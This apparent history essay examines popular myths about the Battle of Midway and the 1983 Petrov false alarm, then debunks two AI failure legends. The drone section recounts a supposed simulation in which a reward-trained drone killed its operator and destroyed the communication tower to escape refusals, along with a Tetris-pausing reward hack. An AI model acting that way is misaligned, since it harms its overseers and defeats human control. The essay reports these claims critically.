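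Wargamespace's blog post *Divebombers Mr Rico Zillions of Em* (2014) attributes the claims about the full decks and the late scout to Mitsuo Fuchida, and sums up his message as "We were that close!" Fuchida led the air attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. At Midway he was aboard Akagi, but appendicitis kept him from flying. He and Masatake Okumiya wrote a book about the battle that came out in Japan in 1951 and in English in 1955 as *Midway: The Battle that Doomed Japan*.

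Fuchida gave these claims their authority, but Americans had made versions of both before him. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Midway Story Never Ends* (2007), Yorktown's air officer told a press conference eight days after the battle that one Japanese carrier had "all its planes on deck" during the attack. *Midway to Understanding* (Dienesch, 2013) points out that the historian Samuel Eliot Morison mentioned the scout's late launch in his semi-official naval history of 1949. Morison also treated the torpedo squadrons' sacrifice as the key to the victory.

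Fuchida's book was less independent as confirmation than it seemed. Francis, in the review essay *The Battle of Midway*, asks what better corroboration there could be than "the words of a former enemy", but notes that the book's two translators also edited it to correct what they saw as errors, and one of them, Roger Pineau, had assisted Morison with his history.

According to HistoryNet's review of *Shattered Sword*, two generations of American historians relied on the same three sources for the Japanese side: Nagumo's report, post-war interrogations of Japanese officials, and Fuchida's account. Walter Lord's *Incredible Victory* (1967) and Gordon Prange's *Miracle at Midway* (1982) kept roughly the same sequence of events, and a 1976 Hollywood film brought it to a much larger audience.

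### Testing the claim about the full decks

Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully's book *Shattered Sword* (2005) did the most to overturn this account. Parshall, Dickson and Tully had already set out the central argument in *Doctrine Matters* (2001), where they asked how long a Japanese carrier needed to launch a strike and whether Akagi had that much time.

Crews had to bring each plane up by elevator, which took about a minute, then move it into position and unfold its wings. The pilots needed a briefing, and the planes needed a final check. The engines had to run for at least 15 minutes before take-off. American crews could warm up engines in the hangar, but Japanese hangars were enclosed and the exhaust would have built up, so Japanese crews had to warm up engines on the flight deck. Some of these jobs overlapped. Parshall and colleagues estimate that preparing 21 planes took about 40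 minutes, plus 5 to 10 minutes for the launch. Japan's official history of the battle, published in 1971, also gives a minimum of 40 minutes.

They then reconstructed Akagi's flight operations from Japanese battle reports. The ship launched and landed the fighters that protected the fleet all morning. These fighters carried only 60 rounds for each of their two cannon, so they often had to come back for more. Crews would have lined up a strike at the rear of the deck, which had to be clear for a fighter to land. Akagi landed one fighter at 9:10, two at 9:51 and three at 10:10. Bombs hit it at 10:25. Crews could not have brought up the strike planes in those last fifteen minutes, let alone readied them. Even if they had started at 10:10, the first plane could not have left before about 10:50.

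This argument is weakest in its reliance on the recorded times, since the reports contain some errors. But for a strike to be ready at 10:25, crews would have had to start preparing it by about 9:45, so the recorded times of the landings at 9:51 and 10:10 would both have to be wrong.

American B-17 bombers photographed Akagi, Soryu and Hiryu from above between about 8:00 and 8:20. The pictures show a few fighters on deck and no strike planes, which rules out the common belief that a strike force was already on deck when Nagumo had to decide what to do about the American ships. They do not show what was on deck two hours later. Nofi, in *Book Review*, says that pictures from some of the dive-bombers disprove the claim about the full decks, but the only pictures the 2001 article relies on are from the B-17s.

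Two other sources describe the moment of the attack. The official Japanese history places the attack planes of all four carriers in their hangars. Richard Best, who led the attack on Akagi, recalled in a 2000 interview that he had seen only six or seven planes on its deck, all fighters. He was speaking 58 years after the battle, but his account agrees with the landing times.

The Japanese navy's standard practice explains why the planes were below deck. Crews fuelled and armed planes mostly in the hangar and kept those assigned to a strike there until they were needed. American carriers routinely parked planes on deck, and Western writers had assumed that Japanese carriers did the same. Standard practice is weaker evidence than a landing time, because officers can depart from it in an emergency.

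Parshall and colleagues also used Hiryu to check whether the Japanese had been about to launch. No bomb had hit the ship, so if they had been, its planes should have been taking off at 10:25. They say its strike was in the air at 10:57. *The Victory—Barely* (Cox, 2017), written by the director of the US Navy's history office, says instead that Hiryu launched by 10:40, because its admiral had ordered its dive-bombers armed in the hangar. If so, Hiryu was either further along than the other carriers or quicker than the 40-minute estimate allows. Either way, it was not launching when the American dive-bombers arrived.

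The planes that American pilots saw on the Japanese decks were mostly fighters. The strike planes, fuelled and partly armed, were inside the closed hangars, where their explosions did even more damage to the ships than they would have done on deck. The story seemed confirmed because the pilots had seen planes on the decks and the carriers had burned as if they were full of fuel and weapons.

### The scout plane that left late

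The claim about the scout plane fails the but-for test. Cox (2017), in *The Sacrifice*, concludes that if the plane had left on time and flown its assigned route, it would have missed the American ships completely. It found them because it left late and cut its route short. Francis reports that Parshall and Tully also concluded that a plane launched on time would not have found the Americans as early as the late one did. The delay was therefore lucky for Nagumo, though he could not make use of it.

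Fuchida also blamed Nagumo for sending out too few scouts, and argued that he should have searched the area in two phases. The plan did leave large gaps, because seven planes each flew out about 300 nautical miles and each crew could see at most 25 miles to either side. But as Dienesch points out, the Japanese navy did not begin to use two-phase searches until mid-1943, and the American fleet also searched in a single phase. Nagumo had no intelligence that American carriers were nearby, and the gaps look like an obvious mistake mainly to people who know the carriers were there.

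### What credit the torpedo squadrons keep

The three carrier torpedo squadrons attacked with 41 planes and scored no hits. Between three and six returned, depending on the source. In the traditional view, the squadrons opened the way for the dive-bombers by pulling the Japanese fighters down to sea level.

The times don't support this for two of the squadrons. Japanese fighters had destroyed Hornet's squadron before 9:40, and the attack by Enterprise's squadron was over by about 10:00. That left at least 20 minutes before the dive-bombers arrived. *Midway Mythos*, an online forum discussion, credits Parshall and Tully with the point that the fighters had time to climb back up.

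Yorktown's squadron was still under attack when the bombs began to fall. It and its six escort fighters occupied about 30 Japanese fighters at low level, so it deserves some credit for distracting them. But Cox estimates that about 45 Japanese fighters were in the air by then, enough to have challenged the dive-bombers if anyone had seen them coming. The Japanese had no radar, and cloud hid the dive-bombers until it was too late. The fighters were also spread out horizontally, because groups of torpedo planes coming from several directions had drawn them to different sides of the fleet.

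The torpedo squadrons have a stronger claim to credit for delaying the Japanese strike. Each attack forced the carriers to turn sharply and to launch and land more fighters, which stopped crews from lining up a strike. Cox estimates that at 10:20 the Japanese were still at least 45 minutes from a full launch, just as they had been shortly after 7:00. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The 80th Anniversary of the Battle of Midway* (2022) credits both the torpedo squadrons and the earlier attackers from Midway with the delay. The old story could not fully credit the torpedo squadrons with this delay because it placed the strike planes on deck at 10:25, and they could not have been there if the attacks had kept them in the hangars.

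It is harder to say whether the Japanese would have launched in time without the torpedo attacks. Nagumo had been told to expect Akagi's and Kaga's torpedo planes to be ready at 10:30, so the rearming alone might have kept them aboard until the dive-bombers came. In that case either the rearming or the attacks would have been enough to delay the launch, just as either lightning or a match would have started the fire in the dry forest. But the attacks also slowed the rearming, so the two causes are difficult to separate.

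Luck did contribute to the American victory, but not in the way it does in the story. Wade McClusky, who led Enterprise's dive-bombers, had missed the Japanese fleet and was running low on fuel when he saw a lone destroyer hurrying northeast. It had stayed behind to hold down an American submarine and was now catching up with the carriers. McClusky took the same heading and, by coincidence, reached the carriers at the same time as Yorktown's dive-bombers, which had taken off much later and flown straight there. Wildenberg (2005), in *Midway: Sheer Luck or Better Doctrine?*, gives more of the credit to superior American doctrine once the fleets had met.

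### Isom's explanation of the delay

Dallas Isom, a retired law professor, also rejected the standard account but explained the delay differently. In *The Battle of Midway*, Isom (2000) asked why Japanese crews could not undo in nearly two hours the rearming they had done in 30 minutes. He argued that the scout's first report reached Nagumo at about 8:00, rather than before 7:45 as historians believed. If so, the crews would have spent longer replacing torpedoes with bombs before having to reverse the work.

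Nagumo's report says he learned of the American ships at 8:00, but its message log contains two earlier orders that make sense only if he already knew about them. At 7:45 he told crews to leave torpedoes on any planes that still had them, and at 7:47 he told the scout to identify the ships. Isom replied that the log was unreliable because it has an almost identical order to the scout at 8:00, which the scout answered at 8:09, and because it records a sighting at 5:55 of American planes that, by Isom's reckoning, had not yet taken off.

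Parshall, Dickson and Tully answered Isom in a 2001 article, arguing that the message's arrival time did not decide the outcome because the fighters kept the decks too busy for a strike anyway. Isom replied in the same issue's letters section, *In My View* (Weintraub and Isom, 2001). He now accepted that the reserve planes had been in their hangars at 7:15 and that none of Kaga's torpedo planes had reached the deck before the bombs fell, but he considered it an open question whether any of Akagi's had.

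But Isom thought his critics were treating doctrine as a set of rules that officers could never break. On their theory, Nagumo could not have launched a full strike even with correctly armed planes and an earlier warning. Isom found it hard to believe that officers would cancel a ready strike so that two fighters could land. Japanese veterans had told him that crews could use a second elevator in an emergency, which would have cut the time needed to raise the planes by almost half.

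Isom was right that the landing times are limited evidence. They show what Akagi's officers did when no strike was waiting on deck, but the officers might have made the fighters wait if one had been. His own theory also has a serious problem. According to Dienesch, American codebreakers at Pearl Harbor picked up Nagumo's reply to the scout at 7:47, which independently supports the time in the log. Isom returned to the argument in a 2007 book. HistoryNet's review of it, *Midway Inquest*, describes the remaining disagreement as being about whether doctrine or Nagumo's particular choices mattered more. That dispute concerns why no strike was ready earlier, and neither side's explanation puts a full strike on the decks at 10:25.

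### The argument about Fuchida's honesty

A separate dispute is whether Fuchida lied. Dienesch reports that Parshall and Tully considered his errors about Midway a deliberate attempt to shift the blame for the defeat onto Nagumo. In *Reflecting on Fuchida, or "A Tale of Three Whoppers"*, Parshall (2010) extended the charge beyond Midway, disputing the stories that Fuchida had demanded a further attack on Pearl Harbor and that he was aboard the USS Missouri at the Japanese surrender in 1945.

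Bennett (2013), in *Research & Debate*, objected that Parshall had openly set out to "bury Fuchida" and should not have started from a fixed conclusion. He also argued that Parshall's mistakes about Fuchida cast doubt on the research behind *Shattered Sword*. In a second piece, *In My View* (Bennett, 2013), he wrote that the two men would probably agree on 99.9 per cent of the history of the Pacific War, but he dismissed Parshall's views on Fuchida as speculation. Bennett may also have started from a fixed conclusion, since he recalled in a blog post, *The US Naval War College Just Posted my Article on Fuchida* (Bennett, 2012), that he "knew there was no truth" in Parshall's article before he decided to reply.

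The naval writer Norman Polmar later took Bennett's side. In *Direct from Genda* (2017), he published part of a 1965 letter from Minoru Genda, the air operations officer aboard Akagi at Pearl Harbor. Genda wrote that there had been "no hot discussions" aboard about another attack, and that Nagumo and his chief of staff had ruled one out long beforehand. He added that he did not know whether Fuchida had expressed an opinion. The letter is good evidence that no argument took place, but it does not show who later spread the story that one had.

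Polmar's evidence concerns Pearl Harbor, not Midway. Even if Bennett is right about Pearl Harbor and the Missouri, Akagi still landed three fighters at 10:10. Parshall and Tully's argument about the decks holds whether Fuchida lied, misremembered or had his account distorted by his editors. The dispute does affect their explanation of why he got the battle wrong, and his motive is much harder to establish than the position of the planes.

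### Why the false story lasted

Fuchida had unusual standing as a witness because he was a famous enemy airman who had been aboard the flagship. Nagumo did not survive the war to answer him, and the logs of the four carriers were lost. American writers had little reason to question a Japanese officer who seemed to confirm what their own pilots had reported.

The language barrier also helped the story survive. Japan's official history contradicted it in 1971, but few Western historians could read Japanese, and parts of that history were translated only decades later. Language was only part of the reason, though, because the US Navy had published an English translation of Nagumo's report in 1947, and Parshall and colleagues took many of their flight times from it. A reader who did not know that a strike needed 40 minutes on deck would have seen little significance in a fighter landing at 10:10.

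The story also suited both sides. Americans could celebrate a victory against the odds, in which the torpedo crews' deaths had directly made the dive-bombers' success possible. Because the codebreakers' work was secret, the public knew little about it until Lord's book in 1967, and the American carriers' presence near Midway looked more like luck. For Japanese readers, the story turned a heavy defeat into a near-victory lost because of one hesitant admiral and one late plane. Japanese historians nevertheless rejected Fuchida's version well before most Western historians did.

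## The 1983 Soviet missile false alarm: how much credit one officer deserves

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly signalled that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false and later became famous as the man who saved the world. Historians could check the popular story of Midway against flight records, but testing the story about Petrov requires working out what Soviet commanders would have done if he had told them something else.

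### The alarm and its cause

Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow that ran the Oko early-warning satellites. The Soviet military had formally accepted Oko for service only nine months earlier. A siren sounded, and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". Within minutes the system reported more launches, five in all by most accounts, and the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK".

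Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russia's nuclear forces, reconstructs what happened next in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). The alarm went automatically to the headquarters of the early-warning army, the next level up. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. But the satellite also transmitted a picture for people to look at, and that picture did not confirm any launch. Petrov then reported that he considered the alarm false.

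A high-level commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how this could have happened. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km up and viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight. That night the satellite, the missile base at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun were in line. High clouds over the base could have reflected enough sunlight into the infrared sensors to imitate the hot gases from a rocket. As different clouds caught the light, the computer would have counted further launches.

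Forden and colleagues call this a guess, though many retellings present it as established. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle, which fits the guess.

### What Petrov had to go on

In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alert. He thought a surprise attack unlikely even in a tense year, and he expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles. The system was also new and known to produce false alarms. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, an interview for the thirtieth anniversary, he added that the alert looked too good, because it had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that a real signal could have passed them all under those conditions.

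RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, also notes that ground radars had not picked up any missiles "even minutes later". This was weaker evidence than it sounds. As Forden and colleagues explain, Soviet radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave about 15 minutes' warning at most, whereas the satellites were meant to give about 30. The radars would therefore have missed real missiles for roughly the first 15 minutes. If Petrov had only ten minutes to decide, as Russia Matters puts it, the radars could not yet have provided much useful information.

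Petrov gave these interviews years after learning that the alarm was false, so hindsight may have made his reasons seem stronger to him than they were that night. But he did not claim to have been sure. He told the BBC that the odds had been 50-50, and that he felt relief only 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened.

### How a false alarm became a story about saving the world

Petrov kept silent for ten years because he thought the failure was shameful for the Soviet army. Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, described the alarm in memoirs that a Russian military history journal published in 1993. Some later accounts date Votintsev's disclosure to 1998. After the disclosure, Petrov gave newspaper and television interviews.

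A small group of admirers then did much to spread the heroic version. The Association of World Citizens, a campaign group, gave Petrov an award in Moscow in May 2004. According to Scoop's *Five Minutes to Save the World*, a Danish film company heard about the award beforehand and filmed the ceremony. At the company's request, the article's author then arranged a second award at the United Nations and an interview with the American newsreader Walter Cronkite. Because the same people were behind much of this, the awards, the interview and the resulting film, *The Man Who Saved the World* (2014), are less independent as endorsements than they look. Petrov himself answered "Nonsense! I was just doing my job" when TIME mentioned his heroism in 2015.

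Some retellings give Petrov powers he never had. The Moscow Times' *The Man Who Saved the World* describes him as having "refused to order the launch of nuclear weapons", but a duty officer at a satellite centre could not order a launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls the word "LAUNCH" on the screen an automatic order to prepare for retaliation, but it was the computer's report of an American launch. The number of missiles also varies between accounts. The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes*, based on an interview with Petrov, reports one launch followed by five more.

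A more important disagreement is over whether Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors. The Arms Control Association relays his later statement that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. The BBC article first says that he decided not to report the launches, then that he telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. Podvig concludes that the alarm had already gone automatically to the General Staff, the military's central command, before Petrov sent his assessment. Forden and colleagues had considered this possible because Petrov remembered superiors calling to ask for more information. If Podvig is right, Petrov could not have suppressed the alarm and could only advise people who already knew about it.

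Accounts of how the military treated Petrov also differ. Votintsev recalled that Petrov's superiors noted his correct actions. Petrov told the BBC that he was reprimanded a few days after the alarm for mistakes in the logbook, and he believed that investigators wanted a scapegoat for a system rushed into service. Both accounts may be true, because his superiors could have approved of his decision and still wanted someone to blame for the system's failure.

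### What would have happened without his report

Several levels of command stood between Petrov and a nuclear launch, as Podvig describes.

| Level | What it did after a satellite alarm |
|---|---|
| Satellite command centre (Petrov) | Checked the alarm and reported an assessment |
| Early-warning army | Added its own assessment and passed both on |
| Air Defence Forces | Warned the General Staff |
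| General Staff | Validated the alarm and contacted the country's leaders |
| Political and military leaders | Decided whether to prepare for a launch and, later, whether to order one |

In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for sending a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders would decide whether to retaliate only after that proof arrived.

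The Soviet Union had chosen to wait before retaliating because its radars gave its leaders too little warning to decide reliably, and because it expected enough of its missiles to survive a first strike. In the early 1980s it began preparing to launch while an attack was still in progress, but even then no one could have given the order until the first warheads had exploded.

Podvig therefore judges that the danger of the incident is "somewhat exaggerated". He told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that "Nobody would've pressed the button." He finds no sign that the higher command centres were ready to treat the alarm as real, and thinks they would probably have recognised it as false anyway. The most they could have done in the circumstances was issue the preliminary command.

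Other descriptions of Soviet procedure are less reassuring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* says that the Soviet Union relied on launch on warning, which means firing before any enemy warhead has landed. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig himself edited, lists launch on warning among the main Soviet options. But according to the same chapter, the leaders could order a launch only after an official "missile attack" signal, which required radars to confirm what the satellites had detected. Since the five missiles did not exist, even on this older account the alarm should have ended once radars detected nothing coming over the horizon.

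Earlier false alarms are the closest thing to a test of how Soviet commanders responded without Petrov. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training exercise on the live computer to impress a visiting party official. This sent a false alarm of a missile attack from China to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army's headquarters cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, a computer processed the path of an American missile used for calibration as if it were real. Nobody began the procedure for retaliation in either case. These cases support Podvig's view, although two alarms are a small sample and neither happened in a year as tense as 1983.

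### The case that the danger was real

Soviet leaders had more reason than usual to believe a warning in September 1983. Their forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people aboard. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and NATO was planning Able Archer, a nuclear exercise that Moscow feared might be cover for an attack. The CIA study *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) concludes that "The War Scare Was for Real".

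People who take the danger seriously can argue that a confirmation from Petrov would have been much more dangerous than the automatic alarm alone, without believing that his silence would have meant war. His centre's job was to validate satellite warnings, so the officers above him would have treated his agreement as evidence. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, the incident could have led to a preliminary command. Podvig agrees that this was possible and notes that the threshold for issuing one was not prohibitively high.

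A preliminary command would have removed a safeguard and authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. The 2001 chapter warns that putting forces on high alert in a crisis can look like a willingness to use them, and American commanders might have drawn that conclusion in 1983. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, feared that Soviet leaders who expected an attack might strike first. Podvig answers such fears by arguing that the Soviet Union had neither the capability nor a plan for a first strike against American strategic forces.

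An American case shows that senior officials don't always wait for certainty. According to the Arms Control Association, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. By his own account, he was a minute from calling Carter to recommend immediate retaliation when he learned that the alarm was false. Soviet procedure made it harder to act on a similar recommendation, but the people following it could also panic.

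Podvig's conclusion still seems better supported. But he acknowledges that there are almost no documents about Soviet nuclear incidents, and that most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Because the records are so poor, the lack of evidence that commanders considered acting is only moderate evidence that they did not consider it.

### Credit for a disaster nobody saw

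After the AWS outage, investigators could start from something that had happened and ask what would have prevented it. With a near miss they have to start from something that did not happen and ask how likely it was. The chance of war if Petrov had confirmed the alarm can be written as a chain:

$$P(\text{war}) = P(\text{accepted}) \times P(\text{prepared} \mid \text{accepted}) \times P(\text{fired} \mid \text{prepared})$$

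The first term is the chance that higher commanders would have believed him. The second is the chance that the leaders would then have issued the preliminary command, and the third is the chance that they would then have fired without waiting for radar or explosions to confirm an attack. Each later term depends on the one before it, because the fear that made commanders accept the alarm would also have made them more willing to act on it.

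Nobody knows these probabilities. If they were, for illustration, 1 in 10, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the chance of war would have been 1 in 10,000, and the claim that Petrov saved the world would almost certainly be false by the but-for test. But Russia Matters quotes an estimate of about 100 million deaths on the first day of a nuclear war, so removing a 1 in 10,000 chance of one would save about 10,000 lives on average. Petrov could have done a great deal of good even if peace did not depend on him.

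The officer's share of the credit also depends on how many safeguards remained after him. If three later checks would each have stopped a launch, Chockler and Halpern's formula would give him a degree of responsibility of 1/4. The designers of Soviet command procedures would also deserve credit, though they have received less public attention.

Praise for Petrov's conduct does not depend on whether he changed the outcome. He did not know how his superiors would respond, and he believed that a mistake could be catastrophic. Podvig told Korducki that it took "courage and guts" to contradict a computer system that the Soviet military was so proud of. That judgement would be just as fair if the General Staff had already decided to ignore the alarm.

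### Human judgement and automated warnings

Writers and politicians often cite Petrov when they argue for keeping people in control of weapons. Vladimir Putin did so at the Valdai forum in October 2026, according to the Russian television news report *Putin, Speaking of AI in the Army, Recalled the Feat of the Soviet Missileman Petrov* (Mamrov, 2026). He said that any algorithm would have treated the signal as clear grounds for a launch-on-warning (*otvetno-vstrechny*) strike, but that an experienced officer had doubted it.

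Petrov knew things that the computer did not take into account, such as how a nuclear war would probably begin. But "any algorithm" is an overstatement, because a program could have applied his rule about small attacks or withheld a final warning until radars confirmed an attack. Engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. Putin's choice of term also weakens his example. Gennady Khromov, who worked on Soviet strategic programmes from the 1960s, defined an *otvetno-vstrechny* strike as one ordered after the first enemy warheads had exploded, although others use the term for launch on warning. By Khromov's definition, a satellite signal alone could not have justified such a strike.

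People also cause false alarms and act on them. A commander set off the 1978 false alarm. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Officers at all but one of the centres recognised the mistake, and those at the other put their unit on alert.

If the later checks would have caught the false alarm, the incident is better evidence for procedures that give people time and independent information than for any one person's intuition. Podvig considers the decision not to rely on launch on warning perhaps the most important protection against false alarms. He also credits the operators' distrust of their equipment, which made them quick to suspect a malfunction. A more reliable system could weaken that second protection, because officers who rarely see a false alarm may be slower to recognise one.

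Russia's nuclear doctrine now allows launch on warning. The 2020 version lets Russia use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking it or its allies, and a 2024 amendment extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that this may be meant to keep opponents uncertain and does not necessarily describe the procedure Russia prefers. If Russia adopted launch on warning in practice, a false report from an officer in Petrov's position would be much more dangerous than in 1983.

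## Two AI failures that never happened: the tank classifier and the Air Force drone

Midway and the Soviet false alarm were real events that people explained badly, but two of the best-known stories about AI failure describe events that, as far as anyone can show, never happened. In one, an army's neural network was supposed to find tanks but learned to recognise the weather instead. In the other, an American military drone killed its own operator in a simulation.

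### The many versions of the tank story

A neural network learns to sort images or other data from labelled examples rather than from hand-written rules. In the usual version of the story, army researchers showed a network photographs of woods with and without hidden tanks. It sorted them perfectly, including photographs held back from training, but did no better than chance on a fresh set. Then someone noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on a day with different weather. The network had learned to detect the weather, which was a confounder.

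Gwern Branwen, a writer and independent researcher, collected about twenty versions of the tank story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Six that show the range come from an essay by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a web page by Fraser (1998), a computing lecture at Rice University, a statistics textbook by Gordon Rugg, an interview with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and a beginner's guide to AI by Blay Whitby.

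| Version | What the network had to tell apart | What it used instead | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Shadows (tanks on a sunny day) | The researchers took more photographs in the same woods |
| Fraser, 1998 | Trees with and without tanks | The sky (tanks on a cloudy day) | The Pentagon commissioned new photographs |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks | Clear or fuzzy pictures | Robot tanks fired at nothing or at everything |
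| Rugg, 2007 | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sunshine or gloom on the steppes | A demonstration for the military failed |
| Minsky, 2011 | Forests with and without tanks | Film developed in two different ways | The researchers noticed within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | Scenes with and without tanks | Morning or afternoon shadows | The network "found" a tank that was completely hidden |

The dates vary too, from the early 1960s to the Gulf War of 1991, and one man remembers hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. Contradictions alone don't make a story false. Accounts of the Petrov incident contradict each other on the number of missiles, but they agree on who was on duty, where and when. No version of the tank story identifies a researcher, a laboratory or an exact date.

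### Minsky, Fredkin and a real Army project

Minsky ought to be the best witness, because he knew most of the early researchers. In Web of Stories' *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, he describes a friend in Italy who had taught a perceptron, an early and simple kind of neural network, to distinguish Bach's chorales from music students' imitations. Minsky looked through the scores and saw that the notes in one corner of the page showed which were Bach's, and his friend confirmed it. He adds that "a similar thing happened" with tanks at "one of our research institutions". This part sounds secondhand, unlike the Bach case, which he had investigated himself.

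The computer scientist Edward Fredkin said the story came from him. In a 2013 email, which Branwen quotes, he recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier at which a speaker described a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin stood up and said it was obvious that the picture with tanks was taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he did not say that anyone had checked this.

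Like the old account of Midway, this one depends heavily on one man's memory. But Fredkin claimed only to have raised an objection, which would explain why nobody can find a report of the failure. Branwen thinks listeners repeated Fredkin's suggestion until people took it for fact, and later tellers invented the missing details, such as how the researchers found out.

Branwen also suggests that the talk may have been about a project at Philco-Ford. In 1962–63, Laveen Kanal and a colleague, N. C. Randall, built a layered network there to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked so well that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. The promised funding then went to another group. If this was the project Fredkin heard about, a promising result became famous as a failure, and secrecy kept the network's makers from correcting the story.

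Fredkin did not name the speaker, so the connection is a guess. There is better evidence that the project was safe from the fault Fredkin suspected. Kanal and Randall first put their images through a Laplacian, an operation that picks out edges. In its simplest form, it replaces the brightness *c* of each point with

$$n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + n_4 - 4c$$

where the *n*s are the brightnesses of the four neighbouring points. Making the whole picture brighter by an amount *b* adds 4*b* to the neighbours' total and 4*b* to the amount subtracted, so the result stays the same. A network that sees only this result can't use overall brightness. It could still use shadows, which have edges, although Branwen notes that the photographs seem to have had similar lighting.

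### How the doubts disappeared

Many people who retold the tank story admitted they had doubts about it. In 1994, Fernando Pereira asked readers of an online forum whether it had "actually happened" or was "urban folklore". Fraser wrote that it "might be apocryphal". But such warnings can easily get dropped. Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that Hubert Dreyfus published the story twice in 1992, in almost the same words. One text introduces it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications", and the other leaves out "the legend of".

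A computing textbook by Linda Null and Julie Lobur, first published in 2003, presents the story as a project the US military carried out. It repeats Fraser's details of the 200 photographs and the Pentagon's suspicion, as well as his joke that the government was now the "proud owner" of an expensive weather detector. Null and Lobur probably took these from Fraser or from a source he had also used, but the book does not include his warning.

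Retelling can also turn an experiment into an accident. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to test whether people could spot the fault. A year later, an article described it as a network that had simply learned the wrong thing.

The AI Incident Database has an entry for the tank story, titled *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*. The description calls the story "potentially apocryphal", but other fields list the US government as the developer, the deployer and the victim. An automatic classifier classified the case as AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals". The entry dates the incident to 20 September 2011 and marks the date as not estimated. That is almost twenty years after the Dreyfus brothers' essay, and it is the same date as an online comment, quoted by Branwen, that calls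 the story "probably apocryphal".

The database also holds a partial copy of Branwen's page, filed as *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011). The copy omits the tellers' names and reverses the order of the paragraphs in each version. Minsky's tank anecdote comes first, and Whitby's remark that he is about to tell "a famous AI urban myth" comes after the myth. In a note on its incident list, the AI Incident Database (2022) named the story as a candidate for removal, but it is still on the list in 2026.

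### The drone that killed its operator

The drone story can be traced to a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) quoted him at length under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?"

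Hamilton described a drone being trained "in simulation" to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. He said the drone earned points for each site, but a human operator sometimes refused permission to strike. "So what did it do? It killed the operator." In his account, the trainers then took away points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to give it orders.

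The Guardian (2023) reported on 1 June that this had happened in "a virtual test staged by the US military", and attributed the claim to an official. Shorter retellings left out more details. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes a widely shared tweet whose text doesn't mention Hamilton or a simulation, although a screenshot below the text does.

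On 2 June, Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that he had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to, because anyone could see that a drone might behave this way. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, also denied that the service had run any such simulation, and said it appeared that people had taken Hamilton's comments "out of context".

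The mistake began with Hamilton, so that last explanation blames the wrong people. His quoted words describe a simulation, and no further context would turn them into a hypothesis. Reporters can still fairly be criticised for publishing before anyone had confirmed the test.

The story also contained reasons for doubt. In its original report, later updated as *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, The War Zone asked how a drone that needed human approval for a strike could have attacked without it. A drone that learns from points could also learn to attack the operator and the tower only if someone had put them into the simulation and let its weapons hit them.

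Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about military AI, was sceptical for a related reason. He said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023) that systems trained with rewards do surprising things, but rarely because they understand their situation and turn on their controllers. More often they follow instructions too literally or find a loophole in the scoring. His example was a program that learned to pause Tetris just before losing.

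The correction did not spread as well as the claim. LBC's *AI drone 'kills' operator in Air Force test* (2023) kept the false event in its headline and added that the US military denied it. The web address of The War Zone's page still includes the claim that the drone went "full Terminator", and a copy of the conference report on the reading site Readwise lacks the correction. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that the retraction made no difference to people who already distrusted the military, because "it could have happened".

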